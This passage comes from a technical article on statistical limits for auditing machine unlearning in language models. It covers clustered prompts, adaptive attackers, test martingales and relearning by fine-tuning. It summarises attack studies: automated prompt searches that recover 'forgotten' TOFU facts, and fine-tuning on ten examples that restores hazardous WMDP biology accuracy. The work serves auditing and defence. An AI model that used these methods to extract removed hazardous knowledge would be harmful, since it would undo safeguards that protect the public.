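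The 48 pairs also come from only two models in one family, a single training seed, and the same eight secrets at all three refusal levels. All four pairs with a single leaking prompt involve the larger model. The smaller model leaked none of its eight secrets at the middle level of refusal training but two at the highest, so more refusal training did not reliably mean fewer leaks.

The researchers did not systematically check whether the 18 pairs without leaks still held their secrets. The refusals may have worked on every prompt in some pairs, while in others the model may never have learned the secret well enough to repeat it. The search settled the matter for only one pair. The second possibility does not arise in the hypothetical audit, because the original model stated all 50 facts.

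### Certifying that no prompt leaks

Feng and Stiller also prove that an auditor must test all N prompts in a list before declaring that none leaks. The proof assumes that the auditor follows a fixed procedure, learns only whether each tested prompt leaks, and must reach the right verdict for every possible pattern of leaks.

Suppose the auditor gets clean results on N − 1 of the N prompts and stops. A model that leaks on no prompt and a model that leaks only on the skipped prompt would both have given these results, so the auditor can't give the right verdict on both.

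Choosing prompts at random and accepting a 5% chance of missing a leak barely reduces the number of tests. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor still has to test 95% of the list, or 3,892 prompts. The auditor could stop earlier by assuming, for example, that the model's leaks never occur alone, but the verdict would then depend on that assumption.

Testing every prompt is practical for 4,096 prompts but not for everything a user might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so a certificate based on queries can cover only a stated list of prompts.

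An auditor with the weights could analyse the model's calculations to try to prove that no prompt leaks. Feng and Stiller show that this problem is *co-NP-complete* for models in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They found a fast method for a restricted design that combines information from the whole prompt only once, at the end, but the problem can become hard again with two such steps. These results apply to simplified mathematical models, not to the Qwen models in the experiments.

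A developer can get a guarantee more easily by adding a filter that substitutes a fixed harmless answer for any answer the judge would flag. Then no prompt can produce an answer the judge counts as a leak. However, the judge may miss a disguised secret, and the guarantee fails if an attacker has the weights and can run the model without the filter.

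## Correlated attempts and the number of independent trials

The hypothetical audit contains 1,000 answers but only 50 prompts. Its 0.30% bound holds for the average over those 50 prompts, even if their success rates differ. But attackers write their own prompts, so the auditor also needs a bound for untested prompts. For that purpose, the 1,000 answers are not exchangeable. If one answer to a prompt leaks a fact, another answer to the same prompt is more likely to leak it than an answer to a different prompt. Prompts that use the same type of attack, such as role-play, may also tend to succeed or fail together.

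Suppose the auditor drew the 50 prompts independently from a large pool, and let p be the probability that one answer to a newly drawn prompt leaks. The upper limit on p depends on how often answers to the same prompt have the same outcome.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this tendency. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) defines it as the correlation between two observations drawn at random from one randomly chosen cluster. In the audit, a cluster is the set of 20 answers to one prompt. If one of these answers leaks, another leaks with probability

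p + ρ(1 − p).

If the first answer leaks and ρ = 0, the second still leaks with probability p, so the first leak gives no information about the second. If ρ = 1, the second is certain to leak too. At p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, the second leaks with probability 20.8%.

Correlation makes an average less precise. The number of successes among m independent attempts has variance m·p(1 − p). If the attempts form a cluster, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ·p(1 − p), and the variance becomes

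m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) obtains the same factor by drawing each cluster's success rate at random. In this model, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p), so it is high when a few prompts leak often and the rest rarely do.

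Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise estimate of the average.

### Four limits from the same record

| Assumption about answers to one prompt | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| ρ = 0.2, beta-binomial model | 379 | 0.79% |
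| ρ = 0.2, design effect | 208 | 1.4% |
| Always the same outcome (ρ = 1) | 50 | 5.8% |

If all 20 answers to a prompt always have the same outcome, 19 of them are redundant. The audit then contains 50 independent trials, and the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

At ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which makes 1,000 attempts equivalent to about 208 independent ones. The formula then gives a bound of 1.4%.

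The *beta-binomial* model assumes that each prompt's success rate is a random draw from a Beta distribution. Hughes and Madden (1993), in *Using the beta-binomial distribution to describe aggregated patterns of disease incidence*, applied it to plant diseases, which often occur in patches. The Beta distribution here describes how success rates vary between prompts, whereas the auditor's prior described uncertainty about a single rate. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), so ρ = 0.2 means that a + b = 4 and a = 4p. The probability that all 20 answers to one prompt fail is

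(1 − a/4) · (1 − a/5) · … · (1 − a/23).

All 50 prompts are free of leaks with probability 5% when a is about 0.0315, which gives p = 0.79%.

To see how the four limits are related, consider the share of prompts in the pool that would leak at least once in 20 answers. The audit tested 50 prompts for this and found none, so the share is at most 5.8%. The success rate per answer is

p = (share of prompts with a leak) × (average number of leaks on those prompts) / 20.

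The average number of leaks can't exceed 20, so p is at most 5.8% however correlated the attempts are. The same limit holds if the auditor draws one wording at random for each of the 50 facts, but it then applies to the average leak rate over all facts and wordings in the pool.

If the answers are independent and leaks are rare, a prompt that leaks at all usually leaks only once, and the limit is close to 5.8%/20, or 0.29%. Under the beta-binomial model, such a prompt leaks 2.7 times on average, which gives a limit of 0.79%.

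The design effect gives a higher limit because it measures variance, and prompts with many leaks contribute most to the variance. When leaks are rare, its value of 4.8 is roughly the average number of leaks per prompt, with prompts weighted by their number of leaks. This exceeds the unweighted average of 2.7 leaks per leaking prompt because prompts with many leaks count more. A test for zero successes, however, depends only on how many prompts leak at all.

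Madden and Hughes (1999) found the same gap in plant disease data. They looked for the number of independent observations per cluster that would give the same probability of finding no disease as the beta-binomial. This number was generally between the effective sample size and the actual number of observations per cluster. In the audit, 20 answers to one prompt count as 7.6 independent answers by this method and 4.2 by the design effect.

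The limit depends on the pattern of leak rates across prompts as well as on ρ. If about 6% of prompts leak in a fifth of their answers and the others never leak, ρ is 0.2 and the limit is 1.2%. If a very few prompts always leak and all the others share the same tiny leak rate, ρ can still be 0.2, but the limit is only 0.37%. No pattern with ρ = 0.2 gives a limit above about 1.2%, so an auditor who knows ρ but not the pattern can safely use the design effect's 1.4%.

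If the clusters differ in size, the design effect can make the limit far higher than necessary. The value of m is then the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen attempt belongs to. If one prompt has 510 answers and each of the other 49 has 10, this average is 265. At ρ = 0.2 the limit is then 14.9%, although counting each of the 50 prompts as one trial still gives a valid limit of 5.8%.

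### Attack types that succeed or fail together

Prompts can form clusters too. In Feng and Stiller's experiment with planted secrets, a rule that favoured prompts similar to those that had already leaked found far more leaking prompts than random draws would have. Leaks were therefore concentrated among prompts that shared a framing or some other part.

Suppose the auditor's 1,000 attempts come from five attack types, such as translation and role-play, with 200 attempts each. In the extreme case where a type either always works or never does, the audit contains only five independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of attack types that work is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. If two in five types worked, five randomly drawn types would all fail 7.8% of the time. To exclude a share of one in ten, the auditor would need 29 types that all fail, regardless of the number of prompts per type.

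Even the 45% holds only if the auditor drew the five types at random from some population of attacks. Auditors normally test the attacks they know about or expect to work. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for inspecting shipments of plants, addresses the same problem. It accepts searching the parts of a shipment most likely to contain pests as a valid way to find them, but rules out using such a sample to make any probability statement about the rest of the shipment. It also warns that a sample chosen haphazardly, without a random procedure, may contain unconscious bias.

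If an auditor writes 50 prompts by intuition, the 5.8% bound has no defined population to apply to, though the failures may still be impressive if the prompts were strong. To use the bound, the auditor has to specify a pool of prompts and draw from it at random.

### Why a clean record cannot reveal ρ

Estimating ρ requires clusters with different results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures the correlation between a language model's repeated judgments of the same item by dividing the observed variance between items by the variance that independent judgments would produce. In an audit with no successes, every prompt has 0 leaks in 20 answers, so both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined.

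*Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2014) compares methods for computing these intervals in large household surveys. It leaves samples with an estimate of zero out of its coverage figures and treats them as a separate problem.

Resampling doesn't help either, because a *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the recorded data, and if every recorded attempt failed, the new samples contain only failures. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding a few invented successes and failures before resampling, which makes intervals more accurate when an observed proportion is close to 0 or 1. But if no real attempt succeeded, every success in the resampled data would be invented and couldn't show whether real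 leaks cluster.

A record of no successes is consistent with a low success rate and little correlation, or with a higher rate and strong correlation. If p is 1%, the probability that all 1,000 answers fail is about 0.004% if they are independent, 2.2% under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.2, and 60% if answers to the same prompt always have the same outcome.

Formulas for zero events in clustered data therefore take ρ as an input. In *Plant-Disease Incidence*, Madden and colleagues (1996) derived confidence intervals for fields in which every sampled plant is healthy, whose limits depend on the cluster size, the number of clusters and ρ. The International Plant Protection Convention considers the beta-binomial ideal when pests occur in patches, but impractical for general use because inspectors rarely know how patchy the infestation is. It allows simpler formulas but warns that the real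 confidence level then falls as patchiness increases.

### Taking ρ from models that leak

An auditor who doesn't want to assume the worst case has to estimate ρ on another model. The original model in the hypothetical audit is a poor choice because it stated all 50 facts correctly, so its results may vary almost as little between prompts as those of a model that never leaks. A partly unlearned model, such as an earlier version from the same unlearning process, would be more informative.

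Published results give some idea of the size of ρ. In the leak@k experiments on TOFU, the model unlearned with NPO leaked in 20.6% of single answers and on 47.6% of questions within eight answers. A beta-binomial model that matches both figures has ρ = 0.45. It predicts leaks on 62% of questions within 32 answers and 73% within 128, close to the measured 62.9% and 74.5%. With ρ = 0.45, the limit for the hypothetical audit is 1.5% under the beta-binomial model and 2.8% using the design effect. But a model can guess the answers to some TOFU questions, and a model that leaks in a fifth of its answers may have a different ρ from one that hardly leaks.

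Ordinary tests of language models also show strong clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an allowance for related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the allowance raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. The factor was 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. These figures concern correct answers to test questions, but they show how much ρ can vary between sets of prompts.

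The value of ρ also depends on which prompts the calculation combines. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* calculates it separately for correct and incorrect responses, because combining them would make an accurate judge's repeated judgments look highly correlated. An unlearning auditor who wants a limit for a pool that mixes well-removed and poorly removed facts should instead calculate a single ρ across both kinds of fact, since an attacker may draw a prompt about either.

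### Average success and the best of several answers

Chouldechova and colleagues measured how jailbreaking success rates vary between prompts. In their framework, each harmful request is one random draw from a population of attack goals, so extra answers to one request don't increase the number of requests sampled.

One study sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 decoding settings, then added two higher temperatures. For the 13-billion-parameter model, about 20% of individual answers succeeded under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

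The average success rate alone was not enough to predict this. If every request had a success rate of 20%, 49 answers would almost always include a success. If a fifth of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the share of requests with at least one success would stay at 20% however many answers were sampled. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success per answer to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success within 49 answers.

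Answers to the same request therefore had the same outcome less often at higher temperatures. A value of ρ measured at one temperature may be wrong at another, even if the average success rate hardly changes.

Scoring a simple attack by the best of several answers can make it look as effective as a sophisticated one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaking methods reported a success rate of 88% for its best method on that model and below 60% for many others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

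When an unlearning audit finds no leaks, the best-of-several count has the advantage that its limit can be calculated without knowing ρ. Someone who draws a prompt from the same pool and samples 20 answers has at most a 5.8% chance of a leak. For 40 answers the limit is 11.6%, because each batch of 20 adds at most 5.8%.

### One answer per prompt

An auditor can avoid the problem by independently drawing 1,000 prompts from the pool and sampling one answer to each. The attempts are then independent, so 0.30% is a valid limit for untested prompts in that pool, with no assumption about ρ.

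For a fixed number of answers, this design also gives the best chance of finding a leak. If an answer doesn't leak, its prompt is more likely to be one that rarely leaks, so a second answer to the same prompt is less likely to leak than an answer to a new one.

Repeating a question has quickly diminishing returns for estimating an average. In an example from Miller, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by a third, taking six reduces it by five-ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the hypothetical audit at ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.2, or 250, so the design-effect limit stays above 1.19% even with a million answers per prompt.

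Obtaining the prompts takes the most effort. A language model can write 1,000 of them quickly, but if they are all variations on five templates, the auditor still has only five clusters. Someone may also have to check that each prompt targets the right fact without revealing it.

Suppose that obtaining and checking a prompt costs 100 times as much as sampling and judging an answer. The audit with 50 prompts and 20 answers to each then costs as much as 6,000 answers. For the same money, the auditor could test 59 prompts with one answer each, which gives a limit of 5.0%. The original design gives a limit of 5.8% whatever ρ is, but this falls to 1.4% if the auditor can show that ρ is 0.2. At these values, 20 answers per prompt maximises the effective sample size. In general, the best number is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of an answer. The single-answer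 design is therefore most attractive when prompts are cheap relative to answers or nobody can estimate ρ.

It also provides almost no information about individual prompts. One failed answer puts an upper limit of 95% on that prompt's success rate, compared with 13.9% after 20 failed answers to the same prompt, considered on their own. A prompt that leaks in one answer out of ten would pass the single-answer test 90% of the time, and an attacker who found it could repeat it.

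Drawing prompts independently from the pool deals with clustering by attack type only for the types the pool contains. If 30% of the pool's prompts use role-play, about 300 of the 1,000 draws will too, and the limit accounts for them correctly. But the limit does not apply to translated prompts if the pool contains none, however many prompts the auditor draws.

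## Attempts chosen in the light of earlier failures

An attacker whose prompt fails will usually read the answer, change the prompt and try again. By the thousandth attempt, the attacker may know a lot about which requests the model refuses and which it nearly answers. An auditor who draws prompts independently from a pool gets a sound limit for that pool, but the limit doesn't cover an attacker who uses earlier answers to choose the next prompt.

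Attempts chosen in the light of earlier failures are not exchangeable, because a success is more likely late in the sequence than early. De Finetti's theorem therefore does not apply, and the attempts do not share a single success rate p. Each attempt still has its own chance of success, and a weaker form of the rule of three holds for those chances.

### A bound on the attempts already made

Let pₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given everything that happened in the attempts before it. It can depend on the earlier prompts and answers in any way. Now define a quantity M that starts at 1 and after t attempts equals

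Mₜ = [no success yet] / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)],

where the numerator is 1 if all t attempts failed and 0 otherwise. If every attempt before t failed, attempt t fails with probability 1 − pₜ, and M then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − pₜ). If attempt t succeeds, M drops to 0. The expected value of M after the attempt is therefore exactly its value before it, so its mean stays at 1 however cleverly the attacker chooses.

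Statisticians call M a *test martingale*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such a quantity as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Here the gambler starts with one unit and bets everything on each attempt failing. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the gambler's wealth has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching c would finish with more than one unit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. M therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

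As long as every attempt fails, M is 1 divided by the product of the (1 − pₜ). So with 95% confidence, at every point in a run of failures,

−ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ) < ln 20 ≈ 3.

Since −ln(1 − p) is at least p, the chances also add up to less than 3. Their average is at most u, the same zero-success bound as for independent attempts. If an attacker makes 1,000 adaptive attempts and all fail, the average chance of success per attempt was at most 0.30%.

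This average describes only the sequence of attempts that the search happened to make. A second search from the same starting point may get different early answers and then try quite different prompts.

M falls to zero after a success and stays there. Ramdas and colleagues call taking this risk "betting the farm" and advise against it, but it does no harm if every attempt fails. An auditor who has had a success needs another method, such as the one in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), which bounds the average chance of success even when that chance changes between attempts.

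### Stopping early and starting again

The bound holds no matter when the auditor decides to stop. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the researcher chose the sample size, or a single stopping rule, before seeing any data. Researchers who check their results along the way and stop when they like them can be wrong far more than 5% of the time. In a survey that Ramdas and colleagues cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

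If every attempt has failed and the success rate is constant, the bound is valid however many attempts the auditor planned. It falls below the true rate p only after about 3/p failures in a row, and the chance of a run that long is about 5%. An auditor who planned 3,000 attempts but ran out of money after 1,000 failures can therefore still report a bound of 0.30%.

The auditor can't restart the count after a leak. Suppose the true leak rate is 1%, and the auditor restarts after every leak until 299 attempts in a row have failed. The auditor will eventually get such a run, after about 1,900 attempts on average, and will then report an upper limit below the true rate. A developer who patches the model after each leak and then retests it will get the same false result if the patches don't work.

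### The next attempt

If every attempt has the same chance of success, and that chance is no higher than the bound, an auditor who has seen 1,000 failures can expect at most about three successes in the next 1,000 attempts. The auditor can't make this forecast if the attacker learns from failures. The bound limits the sum of the first 1,000 attempts' success probabilities to less than 3, but the next attempt could have any probability of success, including 100% if the attacker has just worked out what was going wrong.

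If the attacker's chance of success grows in proportion to the number of attempts, it could have reached 0.60% by the thousandth attempt, and the next 1,000 would then produce about nine successes. If the chance instead doubles every 100 attempts, the next 100 carry as much total risk as the first 1,000, so the attacker could have a 95% chance of succeeding in those 100.

Software engineers have the same problem with *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. Many of these tools use earlier results to generate better inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for simpler tools, which ignore earlier results, substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may stop a test that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach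 the intended level of risk.

Böhme and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that the next input reaches new code, which is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new error. Reaching new code is more common, and it happens even in a test that finds no errors. An unlearning auditor whose judge grades answers could similarly estimate the chance that the next attempt sets a new record score. If full leaks always score higher than partial ones, the first full leak must set a record, so the chance of a new record is at least as high as the chance of a full leak. The auditor would still need an estimator that accounts for learning from earlier attempts.

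Another proposal, in *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), is to borrow a correction from ecology that gives more weight to discoveries in places the search was unlikely to visit. The correction can't help when no attempt has succeeded, because there are no discoveries to weight and the estimate is zero.

### From the auditor's attempts to the attacker's

To put a limit on future attempts, the auditor has to assume something about how they resemble the past ones. Suppose the auditor draws attempts independently from one distribution and the attacker draws from another. Let a(x) be the probability that the auditor makes attempt x, b(x) the probability that the attacker makes it, and s(x) its chance of success. If no attempt is more than w times as likely for the attacker as for the auditor, then b(x) ≤ w·a(x) for every x, and the attacker's success rate is

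Σ b(x)·s(x) ≤ w · Σ a(x)·s(x) ≤ w·u,

where the last step holds with 95% confidence. A paper on information theory, *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), gives the same short proof for the probability of any event under two distributions.

With w = 100, an audit limit of 0.30% becomes 30%. For example, suppose role-play makes up 1% of the auditor's attempts and all of the attacker's. Only about 10 of the auditor's 1,000 attempts then use role-play, and 10 failures on their own give a limit of 25.9%. The other 990 attempts contribute almost nothing to the limit for this attacker.

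The limit is much weaker if the auditor knows only the average of the ratio b(x)/a(x) over the attacker's attempts, not its maximum. An inequality in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) implies that if the average ratio is w, the attacker's rate is at most √(w·u).

| w | Limit if w is the largest ratio | Limit if w is the average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 100 | 30% | 55% |
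| 334 | about 100% | about 100% |

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can easily exceed these ratios. If the auditor draws from 10,000 equally likely wordings and the attacker discovers which one works, the attacker will send only that wording, which makes w 10,000.

If the auditor never sampled some type of attack, w is infinite and there is no limit on that type's success rate. Translation is one such type. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that a model could pass a fixed test of forgetting while the information remained accessible in another language. The paper recommends testing many more routes to the information, but adds that this "cannot certify deletion".

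A different inequality helps if the attacker only rarely uses untested methods. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on false alarms in AI-text detectors, adds the *total variation distance* to the known rate. This distance is the most that two distributions can differ in the probability they give to the same event. If 2% of the attacker's attempts are translations and the rest follow the auditor's distribution, the distance is 2%, and the limit rises from 0.30% to 2.3%. For the attacker who uses only role-play, the distance is 99%, so the limit is 99.3%, far worse than the earlier limit of 30%.

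Both methods require the auditor to know something about attackers who haven't yet attacked. The paper on text detection warns that a numerical guarantee needs a justified upper limit on the distance, and that a small sample from actual use doesn't provide one by itself. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance of a previously unseen failure. It allows testers to choose their tasks adaptively, but only if they know how the test distribution differs from real use.

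An auditor can at least keep a valid limit for a fixed pool while searching adaptively. If every second attempt is a fresh random draw from the pool, 1,000 failed attempts include 500 independent draws, which give a limit of 0.60% for the pool. The auditor can choose the other 500 in any way.

### Plain prompts and searched prompts

An automated search can recover facts from unlearned models that plain questions almost never reveal. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) asked 400 TOFU questions of small Llama models, each unlearned with one of seven methods. They compared asking the plain question, sampling up to 1,000 answers without feedback, and running an automated search that used a judge's scores for earlier answers to choose later prompts. The search tried up to 4,220 prompts per question and stopped at the first success.

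| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 answers without feedback | Search with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| IdkNLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

IdkDPO trains a model to say that it doesn't know. The model unlearned this way leaked nothing in reply to the 400 plain questions. If these count as 400 independent attempts, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.75%. The search then recovered answers to 88 of the same questions (22%). The limit may be correct for plain questions, but it does not apply to an attacker who uses a search program.

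It is less clear how much of the difference comes from learning. The search had about four times as many attempts as the resampling, although resampling had nearly levelled off for IdkDPO, rising only from 4.5% to 4.75% between 500 and 1,000 answers. The first 1,500 of the search's prompts were variations on the original question, made before the program had scores for any other prompt. In a preliminary comparison, Rybak and colleagues found that most successes came in the early rounds. Much of the gain may therefore come from trying many wordings. A test of 4,220 varied prompts without feedback would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

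Some of the recovered answers may have come from the prompts rather than the model's memory. The search program had access to the hidden answer and was instructed to keep it out of the prompts, but one published prompt names the city that the model was supposed to have forgotten. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) abandoned a different automated search because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

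Rybak and colleagues also give no results for a model that never saw the facts, a comparison that is essential with so many attempts. If a lucky guess or an error by the judge produced a false success once in 10,000 answers, and false successes were independent, 4,220 attempts per question would produce at least one false success for about a third of the questions.

This problem is worse for their multiple-choice test, which used 100 questions from the biology part of WMDP. Depending on the unlearning method, the success rate was 21% to 32% before the search and 31% to 93% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The search used the correct answer and the probability of every option, and it stopped as soon as the correct option ranked first. A model with no knowledge of the subject might also choose the correct option for at least one of thousands of rewordings. In addition, one of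 the published rewordings is a different question from the original.

Studies also define success differently. Rybak and colleagues' judge treated answers with leakage scores of around 0.8 out of 1 as failures, whereas *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) counts any score above 0.2 as a success. The second paper does have an example that meets the stricter standard, in which a model with a nearly perfect forgetting score of 0.999 on ordinary questions gave an invented author's exact birthplace when the researchers reworded the request.

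### What the attacker can see

How quickly an attacker learns depends on how much of the model's output is visible. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured this for seven models and three kinds of attack. In one, they made models unlearn pages from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, and then tried to reconstruct each page from its title. They call this attack "relearning", but it leaves the weights unchanged, so these are extraction attempts. Success required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.80 for the whole page, and the attacks stopped after 2,000 queries.

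In rounded figures for all three kinds of attack, attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the *logits*, the scores from which the software calculates each token's probability, needed about 100. With the model's full written reasoning, a few dozen were enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin say that seeing both the logits and the reasoning reduces the number of queries roughly tenfold, a smaller reduction than these figures imply.

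They measured visibility in bits of *mutual information*, the amount by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target. For adaptive attacks, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to this amount, so twice the information halved the number of queries. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 is exact inverse proportion. For attacks that ignored earlier answers, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more information per reply did little to reduce the number of queries.

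Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that the theoretical minimum number of queries is log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per query, where ε is the accepted chance of error. This can't be right in general, because if one reply settles a yes-or-no question, it carries one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of 4.3 for ε = 5%. The measured relationship doesn't depend on the proof of this minimum.

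If these averages hold for the model under audit, an adaptive search of 1,000 queries using only text output is about as effective as 100 queries by an attacker who sees logits. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can see the logits, so an auditor should run the search with the most revealing output available to any attacker in scope.

### Attacking harder than any real attacker

An auditor might reply that none of this matters if the audit is harsher than any real attack, because the limit would then be conservative.

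This argument has to count each complete search as one attempt. A failed search of 1,000 prompts is one failed trial of the search program, which puts the upper limit on the program's success rate at 95%. The 1,000 prompts don't lower this limit, because anyone who repeats the search also tries 1,000 prompts. If the auditor runs a separate search for each of the 50 facts and all 50 fail, the upper limit on the average success rate per fact is 5.8%. A limit of 1% would take 299 failed searches, or about 1.26 million prompts at 4,220 prompts per search.

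These limits apply to anyone who runs the same program for the same length of time. To extend them to other attackers, the auditor has to assume *dominance*, which means that no attacker in scope has a higher average chance of recovering the tested facts from the audited model than the auditor's search does. The auditor also has to say who is in scope and how many attempts they can make, since every success rate depends on a threat model.

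There is good evidence against assuming this without a test. In Feng and Stiller's experiment with planted secrets, a search that scored answers against the true secret still missed secrets that a fixed list of prompts extracted. Rybak and colleagues found that a model's resistance to one kind of test poorly predicted its resistance to another. On WMDP, the models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on ordinary questions and recovered at similar speeds under fine-tuning, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, the search succeeded more often for SimNPO than for NPO.

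The auditor can test dominance on a partly unlearned model that still leaks. If other attacks extract 59 facts from that model and the auditor's search recovers all 59, the search would miss at most 5% of such facts, assuming they are independent draws. This result may not carry over to the model under audit, particularly if the developer has trained that model to resist the same search. Rybak and colleagues suggest using the prompts their search finds for such training. This could make a model safer, but it could also leave the model vulnerable to other attacks even though it resists the auditor's search.

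A more sophisticated attack doesn't always succeed more often than a simple one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied models whose unlearning had altered their internal representations. Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights often restored accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects to near its original level. Gradients can guide a prompt search by indicating how small changes to the prompt would affect the answer, but they were likely to be uninformative in these models. Failed prompt searches, however long, therefore can't establish a limit on what an attacker could recover by changing the weights.

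## Failed relearning runs

To bound what an attacker could recover by changing the weights, an auditor has to fine-tune copies of the unlearned model and count the failures. Each attempt is a training run, which takes far more compute than sampling an answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports runs that each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At that pace, the 59 failures needed to rule out a 5% success rate would take six weeks.

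### Five, ten and twenty failures

| Failed runs, no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this record if one run in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 1.2% |

These bounds cover only what the auditor varied between runs, which is often just the random seed that determines the order of the training examples. In the hypothetical audit, the fine-tuning text varies too. The auditor keeps the same unlearned model, learning rate, number of steps and optimiser (the rule that converts errors into changes to the weights). The 26% bound therefore applies to further runs of the same procedure, not to an attacker who picks a different learning rate.

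The 10 runs produced 500 failed answers, but the answers from each fine-tuned copy form a cluster, so there are still only 10 attempts.

The bound is also limited to the one unlearned model, and doesn't cover the method that produced it. A developer making a claim about the method has to repeat the unlearning with new seeds as well. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with three seeds to compare two versions of a method, and the same version resisted relearning better each time.

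### Recovery after ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo unlearning. They tested the language model Zephyr-7B on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. They applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, and for comparison used DPO, a common form of safety training, to teach the model to refuse such questions. RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards random noise when it reads text from the forget set.

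| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The ten examples came from the retain set, so they did not overlap with the forget set. Łucki and colleagues call them "unrelated", which is a little too strong because WMDP's retain set for biology consists of general biology papers. Still, ten such examples could hardly have taught the RMU model the answers to about 400 more questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

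In 2026, unlearning methods that redirect activations were still vulnerable to fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* steered Zephyr-7B's activations towards either a random direction or one associated with truthfulness in the model. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random direction and 28.2% with the truthfulness direction, both close to guessing. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain little about the hazardous subjects in the test, often restored most of the lost accuracy.

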